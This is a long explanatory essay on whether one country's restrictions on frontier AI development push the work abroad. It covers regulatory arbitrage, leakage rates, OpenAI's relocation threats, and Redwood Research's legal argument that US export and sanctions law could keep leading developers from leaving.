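# Does restricting AI development in one country only move it to another?

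## What moves when one country restricts AI development

A unilateral restriction on building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one that a single jurisdiction (a country, a state such as California, or the European Union) adopts without the others. As with unilateral rules on taxes, pollution and banking, it may reduce the restricted activity or move it elsewhere. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of that argument. The paper also reports frequent industry testimony about a "brain drain" of founders and firms to the United States, Dubai and elsewhere.

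Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how to carry out an activity so that lighter rules apply. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds "scant agreement" on which activities the term covers. He traces the term to discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and warns that a catch-all meaning fosters the belief that all regulation is futile. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, compares several definitions. Frank Partnoy, writing about financial derivatives, used the term for transactions that cut costs or capture profits because two sets of rules differ. Victor Fleischer uses it for deals whose economic substance differs from their regulatory treatment, as when a company with good business reasons to incorporate in Delaware picks Bermuda to save tax.

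Pollman also borrows the legal scholar Annelise Riles's distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, and categorical arbitrage, which exploits differences between legal labels. Facebook used jurisdictional arbitrage shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect, when it rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters handled the data of 1.5 billion users instead of its Irish office. Uber used categorical arbitrage when it classed its drivers as non-employees. The debate over AI is mostly about places, but it also involves labels. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a firm could put a human decision-maker between an AI system and the final decision, then dispute how far the output that reaches the EU comes from an AI system.

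Frontier development means training and improving the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Because that standard rises as models improve, a laboratory that reproduces last year's best model is no longer at the frontier, and a rule written for the frontier may cover different companies from one year to the next.

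### What a frontier developer needs

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI. The money goes on data, specialised labour and computing. In pre-training, the stage where a model learns broad patterns from enormous datasets, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training, which refines the model for particular uses, takes less computing but a lot of labour. A limit on chips therefore mostly affects pre-training, while a limit on hiring mostly affects post-training.

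The chips sit in data centres, which need electricity and land. Both are hard to find even in the United States. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, describe host communities turning against data centres and a Senate bill of November 2026 to speed up the construction of power plants and transmission lines.

Researchers are scarcer than buildings, and many of those in American laboratories are foreign, so a rule against foreign access can shut out a laboratory's own staff. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to a company statement quoted in CounterPunch's opinion column *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026). An essay in Lawfare, a publication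 on law and national security, argues that barring non-citizens from frontier work does nothing to entrench an American lead that came from foreign talent.

A developer also needs investors, customers and its model weights. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic count on European revenue to pay for training runs and data centres, and that the American market alone might not cover the cost. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what a model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

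Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* gives a similar list of what a company would have to move to be fully independent of the American government: its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including model weights. Weights are a file and incorporation is largely paperwork, so both are much easier to move than a data centre, which is a building with a grid connection. As Pollman points out about technology companies in general, the more a jurisdiction's law comes bundled with other things a company wants, such as investment capital and talent, the less the company gains by looking for a better law elsewhere.

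### Five responses to a unilateral rule

A developer facing a rule that only one country imposes can move the company, move only the computing work, or keep its product off that country's market. It can also drop the work or lose it to a rival.

Moving a company means giving it a new legal home and, for the move to mean much, new premises for its staff. CounterPunch urges American AI firms to do both, and to look for a government willing to promise non-interference in return for investment. Governments have also made offers. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, proposed in June 2026 that the EU attract Anthropic's headquarters, an idea The Decoder judged unrealistic.

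Moving only the computing work is less conspicuous than moving a headquarters. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* reports that Chinese laboratories have been sending their data to data centres outside China that run Nvidia chips the United States does not allow to be exported to China. The company and its staff stay at home, and the chips never enter the country. Both kinds of move count as relocation, in which the same developer shifts its company, staff or computing to another jurisdiction. Which part moves matters, because a rule based on where training takes place stops applying when the computing leaves, while a rule based on the developer's nationality or headquarters still applies.

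When a developer withholds a product from a territory, development stays where it was. Under the government order to Anthropic, European users lost access to two models, but no training run had to move to another country. A developer may also choose to withhold a product when it finds the conditions for selling in a territory too costly. The lost revenue may shrink its later training budget, but the decision does not immediately change the amount of frontier development in the world.

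Displacement means that the restricted developer does less and a different developer elsewhere does more. CounterPunch predicts that whatever American firms do not do "will be done somewhere else and/or by someone else", which does not distinguish displacement from relocation. The distinction matters because a company that relocates keeps its staff and safety practices, at least at first, whereas a rival has its own, which may be worse or better. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts political displacement, in which American bans and threats lead other governments to develop their own tools, possibly with Chinese code.

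AI development can move to another country only if that country is able to take on the work. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of "notable" AI models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A model can count as notable if it has a thousand citations or cost more than a million dollars to train, so these figures tend to overstate countries' ability to take over frontier work.

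Finally, the developer may drop the work without anyone else picking it up. This is usually the goal of a restriction, but it is the hardest outcome to observe because a model that was never trained doesn't appear in the statistics.

One rule can have several of these effects at once. A company might cancel one training run, move another to a data centre abroad, and lose some customers to a competitor.

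### What kind of rule it is

The sensible response to a rule depends on what triggers it. A development rule applies to building a model, whether or not anyone sells it, while a market-access rule applies to anyone who offers a model in a territory, wherever it was built. The EU's AI Act contains a market-access provision. Its recital 22, which *Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes, extends the Act to providers established outside the EU to the extent that they intend their systems' output for use inside it.

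A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai escapes any French rule on training. If it still sells to customers in France, the EU's market-access rule still applies, and the developer can avoid it only by withholding the product. The weakness of a market-access rule is that developers can deploy a system internally. A model that is never sold may never trigger a duty tied to sale, however dangerous it is.

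Rules also differ in what they demand. A reporting duty lets the work continue but requires the developer to hand over information. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, lists transparency to regulators, downstream developers and users as one of three sets of obligations that a government could place on frontier companies. A licence requirement makes the developer wait for permission, which it may not get. According to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), the United States began on 16 November 2026 to require a licence for advanced AI chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, it directly affects the Chinese laboratories' use of foreign data centres.

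A developer cannot comply with a ban and continue the banned work, so it can only stop, leave or watch a rival take over. Anthropic has asked California to take a power that falls between a licence and a ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports the company's proposal that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. Most developers might never have this power used against them, whereas all of them would have to file reports under a general reporting duty.

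Developers have more reason to leave a country as the cost of complying with its rules rises relative to the cost of moving. Having to hire a few compliance staff gives a company little reason to rebuild a data centre abroad, but a ban on its main activity gives it a much stronger one. Governments can also discourage companies from building abroad. President Trump announced in November 2026 that American companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", though Daly and Cooper note that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials.

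### The leakage rate, and why it needs a weight

Economists who study climate policy measure this problem with the leakage rate, L, which is the increase a rule causes in an activity abroad divided by the decrease it causes at home. For AI, the measure of activity might be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a rule cuts training compute by 100 units at home and raises it by 30 abroad, L is 30%.

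The leakage rate is 100% when work relocates intact and zero when everyone drops it. Displacement can produce any rate, even one above 100% if the rival needs more computing for the same result. When a developer only withholds its product, there is no fall at home or rise abroad from which to calculate a rate. Researchers have measured leakage in polluting industries and in banking, where they can count tonnes or loans.

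A count of activity is still not a measure of danger. A unit of training in a careless laboratory may carry more risk than a unit in a careful one, and a rule may make the work that stays safer. The following quantities allow for both:

- D is the amount of work that leaves or stops at home, and R is the amount that remains.
- r is the risk per unit at home before the rule, and r' is the risk per unit of the remaining work afterwards.
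- f is the risk per unit of the additional work abroad.

The change in total risk is then

L·D·f − D·r − R·(r − r')

The first term is the risk that appears abroad. The second is the risk that disappears at home when work leaves, and the third is how much the rule reduces risk from the work that stays. A negative total means the rule has made the world safer.

In two invented examples, a rule drives out or ends 100 units of work (D = 100), the leakage rate is 30% (L = 30%), each unit at home carried a risk of 1 (r = 1), and the work that stays is as risky as before. If foreign work is twice as risky (f = 2), the rule removes 100 units of risk at home and adds 60 abroad, so total risk falls by 40. If foreign work is four times as risky (f = 4), the rule removes 100 and adds 120, so total risk rises by 20. When the work that stays is as risky as before, the rule reduces total risk only if L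 is below r divided by f, which is 50% with f = 2 and 25% with f = 4.

In the other invented example, every unit that leaves reappears abroad (L = 100%). D is again 100, r is 1 and f is 2, so the departures alone add 100 units of risk. But 900 units stay (R = 900), and the rule lowers the risk of each from 1 to 0.8, which removes 180. Total risk falls by 80 despite complete leakage. The result depends on how well the rule works at home. If r' were 0.9, the rule would remove only 90, and total risk would rise by 10.

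This is why the type of rule matters. A reporting duty that few developers move abroad to avoid has a small D and a large R, and its success depends mainly on whether reporting makes the remaining work safer. A complete and effective ban has no R, so its success depends on how much of the work reappears abroad and who does it.

The formula is only an accounting device. It uses a single r for the work that leaves and the work that stays, although the companies that leave because of a safety rule may be the riskier ones. If so, the home country gains more than the formula implies. The formula also omits any change in the work that foreign developers were already doing, which could become more hurried if they see a chance to overtake, or more careful if their governments copy the rule. The values of r and f are judgements, because AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide.

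### Four views

One view is that local rules send frontier work abroad. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* says that developers who find audits or compliance too burdensome "might move development" to places with fewer restrictions. Redwood Research represents a second view, that the leading American developers cannot leave because their chips, money and weights are within reach of a government that could block the move. A third view is that rules can reach models built elsewhere, because a developer that wants customers in a large market has to meet that market's conditions wherever it trains. The last is that only joint rules work. Bengio and colleagues support part of this argument when they write that regulatory arbitrage is harder to address without strong international coordination, though they also discuss the costs of that coordination.

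## The case that local rules send frontier work abroad

The case starts from how easily AI crosses borders. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, points out that anyone can copy model weights in seconds and that the methods for producing them are largely published. OpenAI's *Our response to the UK’s copyright consultation* (2025) says, "Laws are set by nations but technologies are borderless." On this view, a country that restricts frontier development on its own can affect only where the work happens.

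Other governments want the work. United Nations University compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast, and warns that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive edge. Danny Tobey, who heads the AI practice at the law firm DLA Piper, and his co-author compare heavy local regulation to squeezing a balloon, which then swells somewhere else. Taken literally, this comparison implies that all the restricted work moves abroad, a leakage rate of 100%, because a squeezed balloon loses no air. But the case against local rules can hold at a much lower rate if the work abroad is riskier.

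The restricting country also loses influence over work that moves abroad, because its inspectors, courts and voters have much less hold over a laboratory outside its borders. Koonin thinks this matters even to people whose complaints about AI concern bias or accountability, because they cannot press those complaints on a developer that domestic lawsuits and elections don't reach.

### What OpenAI told the British government

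The most detailed statement of this view from a frontier developer came from a dispute about copyright. The UK Government had consulted on four options: leave the law unchanged, require licences for all training on copyrighted work, create a broad exception for text and data mining, or create an exception that let rights holders opt out and came with transparency duties. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) argued for the broad exception.

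Asked how the government could encourage companies to train AI models in Britain, OpenAI said they choose locations by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Data centres tie up capital and people for years, so companies build them where the law clearly allows the research. Researchers then gather where the training takes place. OpenAI cited Stargate, its plan to invest $500 billion in American infrastructure, which it said was possible because US copyright law has exceptions such as fair use. It also warned that if Britain demanded more sensitive disclosures than other countries, developers would probably "deprioritize the market".

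This is a lobbying document, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the option it recommended. But it lists energy prices and planning permission for data centres alongside copyright, so even by OpenAI's account, changing the law might not be enough to bring training to Britain. Onward, a British think tank, notes that none of the most prominent language models were trained in the UK, and that Stability AI, a London company, says it trains entirely abroad. Onward blames legal uncertainty. Expensive power and a shortage of chips could also explain these facts, which mostly show that training never came to Britain, not that it left.

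The warning depends on Britain not applying its rule to models trained abroad. If Britain applied the rule to every model on sale there, a company would gain much less by training in Japan or the United States. When the government asked about the copyright status of models trained outside the UK, OpenAI replied that copyright is territorial and that restricting lawful activity in other countries would infringe their sovereignty.

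### Threats to leave, and what followed

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in London that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU enacted the law in 2024 and OpenAI stayed. By February 2025, OpenAI was discussing the Act's transparency duties with the EU's AI Office, suggesting for example that developers disclose rounded figures for the size of their training data. Altman had threatened to withhold a product, which would not have moved any training.

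California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that leaving would not exempt a company, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so no developer had to decide whether to leave. California later passed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in 2026. OpenAI kept its headquarters in the state, but because the new law is narrower, this is poor evidence of what the company would have done under SB 1047.

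The best-documented case is more about money than safety. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to put a new for-profit company at the centre of its structure, which was a condition for $19 billion of funding. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets, could have sued. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, the company's leaders talked about leaving if the state obstructed the change. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to leave. Bisnow, a property news site, noted that the company had signed leases for about 800,000 square feet of offices.

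The dispute ended on 27 October 2025 with a memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, subject to their boards' legal duties, and to give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to moving either one. The memorandum also records that a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and requires OpenAI to tell the attorney general before any material change to that power.

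The state got commitments on location and safety from a company that had talked of leaving. It had leverage that few safety regulators will have, because a lawsuit could have held up the $19 billion. The location commitment covers only OpenAI's headquarters, so the company can still train its models in Texas or Norway.

None of these threats ended in a departure, which is a reason to doubt the next one. But that doesn't refute the view, because a threat can work without being carried out. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In 2026, as Koonin recounts, President Trump withdrew a draft order on AI oversight and issued a weaker one, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. Officials who fear losing the work may weaken a rule before any company has to obey it. That leaves less regulation at home and no relocation for researchers to measure.

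### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin distinguishes between regulating the use of AI inside a country and regulating the development of more capable systems. He thinks governments can regulate its use in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, and that they have already started. But he holds that no single jurisdiction can constrain what capabilities exist. He complains that people who speak of "regulating AI" as one project use the feasibility of regulating use to make regulating development look plausible.

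He gives three reasons why development is different:

1. Verification is hard. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather.
2. Governments keep agreements while they are cheap and abandon them when they are not, and AI brings military as well as economic advantages.
3. The benefits are broad. Oncologists, farmers and teachers will all object to restraint, which was never true of nuclear weapons.

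These are mainly arguments against a treaty. They matter for local rules because, if Koonin is right, other governments won't copy one country's costly restriction.

He addresses relocation directly in discussing a proposal to supervise AI laboratories as governments supervise banks. He argues that bank supervision works because banks are captive: they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A laboratory that found its supervisor intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". He gives no example of a laboratory doing any of these to escape a rule.

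Some of the three exits are easier than others. A developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, and no regulator can recall them afterwards, whereas moving a frontier training programme means finding chips and power for it elsewhere. Koonin writes that a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account, and his example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented machines. That fairly describes building a capable model, but not frontier development in 2026. He also describes dozens of nations as working at the frontier, but most of the notable models that Bengio and colleagues count come from the United States and China. His case is much stronger for the spread of existing models than for the departure of the companies that build new ones.

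Koonin's recommendations are milder than his argument might suggest. He would require frontier laboratories operating in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and incidents, and to open those records to a government body that could demand mitigations. He opposes approval before release, and says that a rule which slows Western developers without slowing others equally is "not a safety policy". These positions are consistent only if documentation burdens a laboratory less than leaving would. On his own terms, then, he objects to burdensome local rules, but his paper doesn't try to measure how burdensome a rule must be before laboratories leave.

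### A game between companies and governments

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game, in the economist's sense of a situation where each player's best move depends on what the others will do. It begins inside one country:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. Companies decide whether to comply or evade.
3. If they evade, the regulator either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending the law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
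4. Companies decide whether to withdraw from the market altogether.

A country can end up with no regulation, or with rules that companies obey, partly evade, or avoid by leaving. Google, for example, pulled out of China rather than obey its censorship laws.

Whether a company complies, evades or withdraws depends on the cost of each option, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a market earns a company 50 a year and compliance costs 20. Evasion costs 5 if the regulator tolerates it and 45 if the regulator pursues it. If the probability of pursuit is p, evasion costs 5 + 40p on average, which is less than 20 only when p is below 37.5%. Above that, the company complies. Withdrawal would cost it the whole 50, so a threat to withdraw would not be credible. If compliance instead cost 60, and the regulator were certain to pursue evasion and make it cost the company 70, withdrawal would be the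 cheapest option and the threat would be credible.

Governments compete to host AI companies, which bring investment and entrepreneurs. This gives each government a reason to offer lighter rules, and companies can use one country's offer to press another for concessions. Some companies also capture the regulator, so that the rules serve them instead of the public. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies did this to the Irish privacy regulator, and that the French developer Mistral partly managed it in the EU. Each government that loosens its rules gives the others more to lose by staying strict. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded several AI safety measures, which Lancieri and colleagues read as a possible invitation for companies to move operations to the United States.

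They see four ways the international game could settle:

- Many countries keep their own rules and put up with some arbitrage. This works when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from selling one product everywhere.
- Governments harmonise their rules because the differences have become too costly, as competition authorities partly did with merger reviews.
- One large jurisdiction regulates early and strictly, and companies adopt its standard worldwide to avoid making several versions. Apple did so with USB-C chargers after an EU mandate.
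- Countries insist on fully separate regimes whatever the cost, and companies must build a different product for each market or abandon some of them.

Lancieri and colleagues expect something close to the last of these, which they call strategic fragmentation. Governments would guard their independence over computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where it benefits them. In *AI regulation*, the journal article behind the model, Lancieri (2025) describes a trade-off between the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation, and expects like-minded countries to form clubs under pressure towards isolationism.

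None of the four outcomes is a mass departure of developers to lenient countries. Arbitrage appears as a pressure that shapes the rules, and it would be worth less in the fragmented world that the three expect, because each market would impose its own conditions on the companies selling there. In the single-country game, "withdrawal" means giving up a market. Training abroad while still selling at home, the move that matters most for a development rule, can only appear as a form of evasion.

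Under the model, whether restrictions push development abroad also appears to depend on the country. For a European government, the lenient jurisdiction is the United States, which already has the chips, the capital and most of the leading laboratories. A developer leaving the United States to avoid a rule would need a host that is both lenient and equipped, and Lancieri and colleagues don't name one. The United States has also not become uniformly lenient since they wrote. Congress did not enact the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that they mention.

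### Abiri's reply

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He says this belief assumes that a short burst of speed from deregulation produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that winning the race makes a country safer.

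Most of Abiri's evidence against the second assumption comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" in which firms test products under supervision. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both show that a well-run regulator can be quick, though drug review still takes most of a year. Some of the other evidence is weaker. Abiri presents one survey as early data on AI regulation, but the 57% of institutional investors who called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth were talking about digital assets. He also concedes that bad rules do hold firms back, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform passed after the 2008 crisis, added over $50 billion a year to the sector's costs.

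China, the country that opponents of regulation most often say would benefit from Western restraint, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, as Abiri points out. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators completed a security assessment. This is evidence against the view that China is an unregulated rival, but it also shows that a safety rule slowed a developer down.

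Abiri's discussion of companies moving away relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford. She attributes Europe's technology gap chiefly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less to digital regulation. If she is right, many of the founders who leave Europe would do so even if a safety rule were repealed.

On security, he answers that leads in AI last months while the dangers of skipping oversight persist. A country that races ahead without safeguards soon faces adversaries who can use the same capabilities, first for disinformation and cyberattacks and later for biological weapons. Eventually it faces systems that nobody controls.

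Abiri argues against a claim about the AI race, and a person could accept his argument and still believe that strict rules push laboratories abroad. Some of his evidence even supports that belief. He argues that no lead lasts because researchers change employers and countries, developers publish their models, and the cost of matching an earlier result falls quickly. Under the same conditions, a foreign rival could pick up work that a rule had stopped at home. Koonin sees the same diffusion and concludes that local restraint achieves little, while Abiri concludes that a country loses little by being careful, because speed would not have given it a lasting advantage. Which of them is right depends less on how fast AI spreads than on whether domestic rules make the work that remains at home safer, and whether the work taken up abroad is more dangerous.

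### What the view has to assume

For a local rule to send frontier work abroad and leave the world worse off, several things have to be true.

1. Complying costs the developer more than moving, or more than the market is worth to it. This is an empirical matter, and the answer will differ between a reporting duty and a ban.
2. Somewhere else has the chips, power and staff to take the work, and the developer's own government lets it go. The first half is empirical and the second is partly a question of law.
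3. The rule does not follow the developer. Legislators settle this when they choose between regulating where a company trains and regulating what it sells.
4. If the developer stops instead of moving, a rival does work that it would not otherwise have done. This too is empirical but hard to observe, because a rival that was already expanding will look like one that the rule helped.
5. The work that appears abroad carries more risk than the rule removes at home, which is partly a matter of judgement.

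The claim about lost influence also depends on the assumption that the home government would have used its influence well. Koonin prefers that American and allied laboratories hold the frontier because they work under democratic norms and "some transparency obligations". That preference is partly a value judgement, and the case for it is weaker when a country keeps its laboratories by imposing no such obligations.

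## The case that leading developers cannot leave

A developer's threat to leave assumes that its own government would let it go. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, argues that the US government could stop an American frontier company from leaving and probably would. Redwood considers a company that wants to escape democratic backsliding, government retaliation or strict federal regulation. Such a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights. It would also have to stop using American cloud providers, because the government could enforce its restrictions through those providers.

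The president could stop a developer from leaving without going to Congress, since one existing law covers exports and another covers dealings with foreigners. Redwood thinks this would be much easier than nationalising a company, because under existing precedent a president cannot seize private property without the consent of Congress. It concludes that AI companies gain no bargaining power by threatening to relocate.

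### Taking the chips

The Export Administration Regulations, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, determine when goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses need a licence to leave the United States. Redwood argues that a company moving its own AI chips to its own building abroad is exporting them, even though it sells nothing. The regulations support this, because the definition in *§ 734.13 Export* covers the "sending or taking of an item out of the United States, in any manner", and doesn't mention a sale.

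But not every export needs a licence. In an older text of the regulations, hosted by the online law library Chan Robles, an item subject to the rules needs a licence only if another provision requires one. A company might therefore be free to take chips to a friendly country until the government added a restriction. Redwood says the president can do so at will by changing which items the controls cover.

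Commerce can also act against a single company with an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

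Redwood's argument from precedent is weaker than its argument from the regulations. Redwood cites the restrictions on exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but those kept American products from a foreign buyer. It gives no example of the government stopping an American company from taking its own equipment to an allied country.

Moving abroad in secret looks hopeless for a leading developer. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but Redwood estimates that a frontier company would need to move millions. Even one million would take 500 batches of 2,000. Hundreds or thousands of staff would know about the plan, and any cloud provider, bank or shipping company that helped would also be breaking the law.

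### Taking the money and the weights

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency control dealings that involve foreigners. The text published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, covers foreign exchange and any bank transfer in which a foreign country or national has an interest. PolicyRisk's *§1702 Presidential Authorities* also describes a power to block or undo almost any deal involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. A company could hardly move abroad without a foreign bank, landlord or electricity supplier. Redwood is therefore probably right that the law would cover some part of any move, even if the company left all its chips behind.

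The president would first have to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and the statute requires a new declaration of emergency for each new threat. Redwood expects the loss of American control over frontier AI to qualify. A company could reply that a decision made in San Francisco is not a foreign threat. Redwood also argues that a recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs would not apply, because tariffs are taxes and an order blocking a departure would be an outright restriction.

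The legal argument is weakest for model weights, which are also the easiest thing to move. Redwood says that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. A commenter on the essay objected that export restrictions did not appear to cover AI weights, and the objection seems right for the ordinary case. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. It would also have covered some weights trained abroad, if the chips were made with American technology or equipment. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, including the list entry that would have covered weights.

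IEEPA may not fill the gap, because it bars the president from controlling "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, these arguably include Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs. However, the Review also says that giving a foreigner access to weights probably counts as releasing technology under the export regulations, which gives Commerce a plausible basis for restricting the weights by letter. The government could therefore make moving the weights illegal at short notice, but a company that saw this coming could send the file first. Redwood replies that the authorities would probably notice, because a highly capable model would appear abroad without the training run needed to produce it. But noticing would help the government much less if the transfer was legal when it happened.

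### Staying at the frontier afterwards

Redwood accepts that individuals could leave with their own money and start again. It calls this "cut losses and escape" and expects the company to lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead.

Part of the reason is that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the data centres, have almost all of their AI capacity in the United States, although Redwood concedes that it could not find good estimates for every frontier company. A company that had already built abroad would still need new chips, and Redwood argues that Washington could cut these off by threatening chip manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. A reader pointed out that the location of existing hardware hardly matters over two years or more, and that Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has most of them made elsewhere. The point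 about ageing hardware is fair, but Redwood's supply argument depends on whether the factories still need American tools when the company leaves, not on where they are.

Money is a separate obstacle. If the US government imposed sanctions, every international bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to refuse the company, which would struggle even to pay salaries. One commenter thought the essay's case could have rested on investment alone. He cited figures from Crunchbase, a business database, that put American venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion, about 60% of the world total, compared with $58 billion in Europe. However, American investors might keep funding a company that moved to Paris, as long as their government allowed it.

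A company might leave gradually, by building its new data centres abroad while the old ones at home wore out. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted that as well. According to Redwood, it required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States, so a developer with a million chips at home could have run no more than a million abroad.

Redwood cites the rule as a sign of political will, but the government's later decision not to enforce it is at least as informative. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, reports that the Trump administration adopted this non-enforcement policy, and Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". So nobody learned whether a limit on overseas computing would hold. Redwood expects the government to stop developers from leaving, but that same government gave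 up the one general rule against moving abroad gradually.

### Who would want to stop them

The essay's prediction depends on the president wanting the company to stay. Redwood expects a frontier company leaving to cause about as much uproar as Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It points out that both parties treat American leadership in AI as a national security matter, and that Washington has pressured allies before, for example to enforce chip restrictions against China.

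Commenters asked how this fitted with a president who was allowing Nvidia to sell chips to China. The essay's author accepted the chip sales as weak evidence that the administration might be more permissive than he would otherwise think, but saw three differences:

- Chip sales earn profits, jobs and tax revenue at home, while a departing developer takes some of its profits away.
- A government can defend chip sales as a way to make other countries rely on American companies, and has no such defence for letting a headquarters go.
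- It can stop selling chips later, but it would find it hard to make a company come back.

These are good reasons for a president to block a departure, but they don't guarantee that he would. Redwood lists strict federal regulation among the motives for leaving, and such a law might come from a Congress at odds with the president. His powers to block a departure without Congress are discretionary, so a president who disliked the law could decline to use them, or could let one favoured company go and hold another back.

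Another commenter thought the main obstacle was that companies had nowhere to go, since any country rich enough to host a frontier company was part of the American, Chinese or European sphere. The author suggested that Saudi Arabia might work if the money was available, and that a company which built near-human AI in Canada might make Canada more independent. The commenter replied that a company with a system that powerful would already have given it to the country it was in, whose soldiers could take the servers. The commenter seems right about timing, because a company has the most leverage over its government when the government has the most reason to keep it.

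Even a determined president could use these powers only at the national border. They could not stop a developer from moving from California to Texas, so they are irrelevant to OpenAI's talk of leaving California. The argument also does not apply to Britain or France, because a developer leaving either country for the United States would move closer to the chips and the investors.

### What could leave anyway

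One commenter pointed out that a company can also move its headquarters and keep renting American data centres. Redwood would not count this as leaving, because the US government could still cut off its access to them. But the move might be enough for a company that only wanted to avoid a law on companies headquartered in the US. Lawmakers could prevent that by making the law also cover training on American soil.

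Researchers can leave too. Another commenter gave the example of Mistral. Its founders and many of its staff came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and the US government had not objected to Mistral and similar companies hiring from American laboratories and buying American chips. The author agreed that staff could probably leave, but doubted that they could catch up without the money, chips and intellectual property they left behind. He also expected a stronger reaction if many people left at once than if a few left at a time.

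If companies cannot relocate, rivals abroad may take up the work they stop, and blocking exits does much less about this displacement. Suppose a federal ban covers 100 units of work, and rivals abroad take up half of whatever stops. If companies are free to leave, 60 units might relocate and 40 stop, of which rivals take up 20, so the leakage rate is 80%. If the government blocks every exit, all 100 units stop and rivals take up 50. Leakage falls to 50%, and different developers now do all the work abroad. These numbers are invented, and the true share that rivals take up could be much lower or higher, but blocking exits would bring leakage down to zero only if rivals took up nothing.

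The argument that a country can keep a company from leaving also depends on frontier training needing a huge number of chips. If better methods cut the requirement from a million chips to 20,000, a company would need to smuggle ten batches instead of 500. If developers learned to train across many small sites, inspectors would have more places to watch, and a company could rent capacity from several foreign providers without building anything conspicuous. Export controls on chips would then matter less and controls on weights would matter more. This would weaken the argument, because the law on weights is its least settled part.

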